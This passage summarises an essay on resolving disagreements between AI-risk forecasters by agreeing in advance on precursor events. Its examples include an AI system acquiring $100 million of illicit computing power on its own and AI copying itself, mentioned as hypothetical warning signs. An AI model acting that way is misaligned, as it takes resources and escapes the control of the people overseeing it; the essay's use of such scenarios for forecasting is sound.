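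As a remedy, the essay proposes that opponents agree in advance on an event that would have to come before a catastrophe, and on which direction it should move their estimates. Its example is an AI system that acquires $100 million of illicit computing power on its own. The collaboration's question about mathematics fails this standard, but its question about AI copying itself comes close to meeting it, because a positive answer would raise both groups' medians.
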